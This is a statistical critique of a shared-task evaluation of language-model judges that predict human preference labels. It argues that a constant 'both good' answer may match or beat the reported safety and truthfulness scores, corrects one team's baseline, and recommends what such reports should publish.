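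### A safety score of 94% against a constant answer

The safety gap is real if the overview's scores are right, but it doesn't show that VerbaNexAI can recognize harmful responses. That depends on how many of its 1,175 correct answers it could have got by always choosing the same label, and the overview doesn't give how often each label occurs in the test split.

The best substitute comes from the organizers' follow-up benchmark in seven languages, described in *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026). Its English part has 1,242 comparisons from 125 instructions, so it is probably almost the same data as the test split, although the two papers list different versions of GPT and Claude as sources of the responses. Ties make up 96.0% of the English labels for safety, 85.7% for truthfulness, 52.4% for relevance, 46.5% for naturalness and 13.8% for overall quality.

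These figures combine "both good" with "both bad", so they are upper limits on what the constant answer "both good" could score. On safety, the limit is 1.9 points above VerbaNexAI's accuracy and 12.7 points above FHS's. VerbaNexAI would beat the constant answer only if annotators had called both responses harmful in more than about 23 comparisons. None of the 99 development comparisons has that label, which is compatible with a true share of up to 3.7%, or about 46 comparisons. VerbaNexAI therefore probably scores slightly below the constant answer on safety, and at best slightly above it.

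VerbaNexAI made 73 mistakes on safety. Only about 50 of the test comparisons should be decisive, so it could have gotten anywhere from none to all of those right.

On truthfulness, the constant-answer baseline would beat VerbaNexAI unless more than 10.5% of comparisons were labeled "both bad", and it would beat FHS unless more than 5.2% were. The development split has 2 such labels out of 99, with a Wilson interval of 0.6% to 7.1%, so VerbaNexAI is almost certainly below the baseline and FHS probably is too.

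Few comparisons on overall quality are ties, so the more common of "A" and "B" must be the label for at least 43.1% of them. All three teams score below that, and only the organizers' untrained Llama judge scores above it, at 49.6%.

The development split is a poor guide to the test labels on some criteria. Ties make up 70% of its relevance labels and 27% of its naturalness labels, compared with 52% and 47% in *PRIMEAPE*. This may be partly because the split lacks news articles. Its longest instruction has 77 tokens (words or pieces of words), while the news instructions in the full dataset average 187.

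An exact baseline requires the four original labels for the test split. The labels released with *PRIMEAPE* record only A, B or a tie, so they give the share of ties but not the share of "both good". The organizers could have supplied the missing figures by adding one row to their results table.

### One average, opposite orderings

VerbaNexAI leads FHS by 3.1 points on average, but FHS is ahead on relevance, naturalness and truthfulness. VerbaNexAI leads on safety by 135 hits and on overall quality by 366. Without overall quality, FHS would have the higher average, 64.8% to 61.4%. The baseline has the lowest average of any system but the highest score on overall quality.

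Label shares may explain much of this. In the overview, FHS's accuracy is highest on safety, followed by truthfulness, relevance, naturalness and overall quality, and the shares of ties follow the same order. A classifier that usually answers "both good" would produce this pattern, including the 10.1% accuracy on overall quality, which is far below the 25% expected from random guessing.

The constant answer "both good" would do well on the official ranking, where the winning average was 57.0%. Its average accuracy could be at most 58.9%, the average share of ties. It would score about 56% if "both bad" labels are as common as in the development split, where they average 3.0%. VerbaNexAI didn't give a constant answer on every criterion, since always answering "both good" on overall quality would have scored at most 13.8%, and VerbaNexAI scored 39.4%. But a ranking in which a constant answer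 might come first or second is weak evidence of which system predicts preferences best.

### A baseline from another split

UTK fine-tuned Llama 3 on the 99 development comparisons. Gunti and Rorissa compare this model's test scores with a baseline apparently scored on the development split. Using the overview's baseline scores for the test split instead changes the gain on every criterion:

| Criterion | Gain in UTK's paper | Gain with both models on the test split |
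|---|---|---|
| Relevance | +16.8 points | +6.2 points |
| Naturalness | +3.7 points | +3.8 points |
| Truthfulness | +27.5 points | +20.7 points |
| Safety | +35.8 points | +31.0 points |
| Overall quality | −9.4 points | −16.6 points |

Gunti and Rorissa conclude that fine-tuning made the model better on safety, truthfulness and relevance but worse on overall quality. The correction does not change the direction of any of these effects. The corrected relevance gain has a z of 3.2, or 1.9 with a design effect of 2.8, and the corrected loss on overall quality is almost twice as large as they report.

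The gains on safety and truthfulness are well beyond noise, but they don't establish that the model judges either quality better. Most of its training labels for these criteria were "both good", so its accuracy could have risen because it predicted that label more often. Its safety accuracy, 49.0%, is still about half of what it would probably get by always predicting "both good".

### What the organizers and the winners concluded

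Mikhailov and colleagues write in the overview that the results show "meaningful progress in preference modeling, particularly for the truthfulness and safety criteria". A constant answer scores higher on those two criteria than on the others, and probably no team beat it on either. The scores can't support a claim of progress without a comparison to the constant answer.

Their table contradicts their further claim that UTK outperformed the baseline in all categories, most notably in relevance and naturalness. UTK got 207 fewer hits than the baseline on overall quality, and its two smallest gains were on relevance and naturalness. The naturalness gain has a z of only 2.1, or 1.2 after accounting for the design effect.

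VerbaNexAI only predicted how people had labeled responses from other language models, so its scores don't show that it produces safe responses and maintains high factual accuracy, as Almanza-Gonzalez and colleagues interpret them. The simpler explanation for its much lower naturalness score is that "both good" is the right answer less than half the time on naturalness, but usually right on safety and truthfulness. Almanza-Gonzalez and colleagues suggest instead that the system favors accuracy and safety over expressive language.

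Almanza-Gonzalez and colleagues also report nine development runs with different models and prompting methods. Eight of the nine accuracies correspond to whole numbers of correct predictions out of 150, which suggests that each of those runs used 30 comparisons with five labels each. Llama 3.3 70B scored 73.3% with four examples chosen for their similarity to the test prompt and 67.3% with four random ones, and they conclude that careful selection significantly improves performance. The difference is nine correct predictions, which would be significant in a paired test only if at most 21 of the 150 predictions were right in one run and wrong in the other, even if the five predictions from each comparison are treated as independent.

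Nothing suggests that the search over settings inflated the winning score. According to the overview, the team submitted a system built on the much smaller Llama 3.2 1B. That system scored 56.7% in development, well below the best run, and almost the same on the test split.

### A model results table

The table below shows how the organizers could have presented two of the systems. It uses the overview's scores on 1,248 comparisons and the tie shares from *PRIMEAPE*. The 95% intervals for each system are Wilson intervals with an effective sample size of 446, which is 1,248 divided by a design effect of 2.8. The intervals for the gap use the same design effect.

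| Criterion | Ties among labels | VerbaNexAI | FHS | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 52.4% | 573 hits, 45.9% (41.3 to 50.6) | 638 hits, 51.1% (46.5 to 55.7) | −5.2 (−11.8 to 1.3) |
| Naturalness | 46.5% | 378 hits, 30.3% (26.2 to 34.7) | 554 hits, 44.4% (39.8 to 49.0) | −14.1 (−20.4 to −7.8) |
| Truthfulness | 85.7% | 938 hits, 75.2% (70.9 to 78.9) | 1,005 hits, 80.5% (76.6 to 83.9) | −5.4 (−10.8 to 0.1) |
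| Safety | 96.0% | 1,175 hits, 94.2% (91.6 to 96.0) | 1,040 hits, 83.3% (79.6 to 86.5) | 10.8 (6.7 to 14.9) |
| Overall quality | 13.8% | 492 hits, 39.4% (35.0 to 44.0) | 126 hits, 10.1% (7.6 to 13.2) | 29.3 (24.0 to 34.7) |

The organizers could improve this table by measuring the design effect instead of assuming it, calculating paired intervals for the gaps, and replacing the share of ties with the accuracy of always giving the most frequent label.

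### What to publish

*PRIMEAPE* follows several of these practices. It reports always-tie and majority-label baselines alongside the scores of twelve language-model judges, and only the best judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, beats the majority-label baseline on accuracy (68.8% against 66.0%, averaged over languages). It resamples whole instructions to get intervals for the effects of different judge prompts, and it states that one annotator labeled each comparison. But its main results table gives no intervals for the judges' scores.

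A report on per-criterion accuracy should include:

- **Counts.** Give hits and comparisons for every score, and state how many answers the scoring program couldn't read. On the English comparisons in *PRIMEAPE*, Llama 3.1 8B gave a usable answer 69.0% of the time with one prompt and 97.9% with another.
- **Label shares.** Give them for the split that produced the scores, along with the accuracy of the best constant answer.
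- **Clusters.** State the number of prompts, identify the prompt behind each comparison, and say whether the development and test splits share any.
- **Interval method.** Name the method and what it treats as independent, such as "Wilson, adjusted for clustering by prompt" or "bootstrap over prompts, 10,000 resamples".
- **Paired differences.** For each important pair of models, give the gap, its interval and the two discordant counts.
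- **Models and settings tried.** Say how many there were, which data decided between them, and which version produced the published score. In *PRIMEAPE*, the same judge came first with all three prompts in only 4 of 35 combinations of language and criterion. UTK's settings also differ between sources, with five passes through the training data in its own paper and three in the overview.
- **Predictions for each comparison.** A file with these and the human labels lets readers calculate almost everything else on this list.

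The last item would have taken the ELOQUENT organizers little effort, because they already required teams to submit their predictions as a table with one row per comparison. The results for all four systems amount to about 25,000 labels.

### Wording the result

The wording should reflect whether the data show a difference, leave the question open or rule out a difference large enough to matter. Two of these examples use the ELOQUENT scores from the overview, and the third is invented:

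- Clear gap: "VerbaNexAI matched the safety labels more often than FHS, by 10.8 points (95% interval 6.7 to 14.9). Always answering 'both good' would probably have matched them more often than either system."
- Unresolved gap: "UTK scored 2.7 points higher than VerbaNexAI on naturalness (95% interval −3.4 to 8.8). The test does not show which system is more accurate."
- Equivalence: "The two judges' truthfulness accuracies differed by 0.2 points (90% interval −1.4 to 1.7). This is within the 2-point margin we chose before testing."

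In the second example, it would be wrong to write that the two systems "perform similarly", because the interval includes a gap of almost 9 points. The interval in the third example is so narrow that, with 1,248 comparisons and a design effect of 2.8, the two judges must disagree on only about 4% of comparisons.

The ELOQUENT table does not support a claim that any two systems are equivalent to within 2 points. Only VerbaNexAI and the baseline have accuracies that close on any criterion, and they differ by 1.1 points on naturalness. If their errors are treated as unrelated, the 90% interval for that gap is −1.9 to 4.1 points, which extends past the 2-point margin even before any adjustment for shared prompts.
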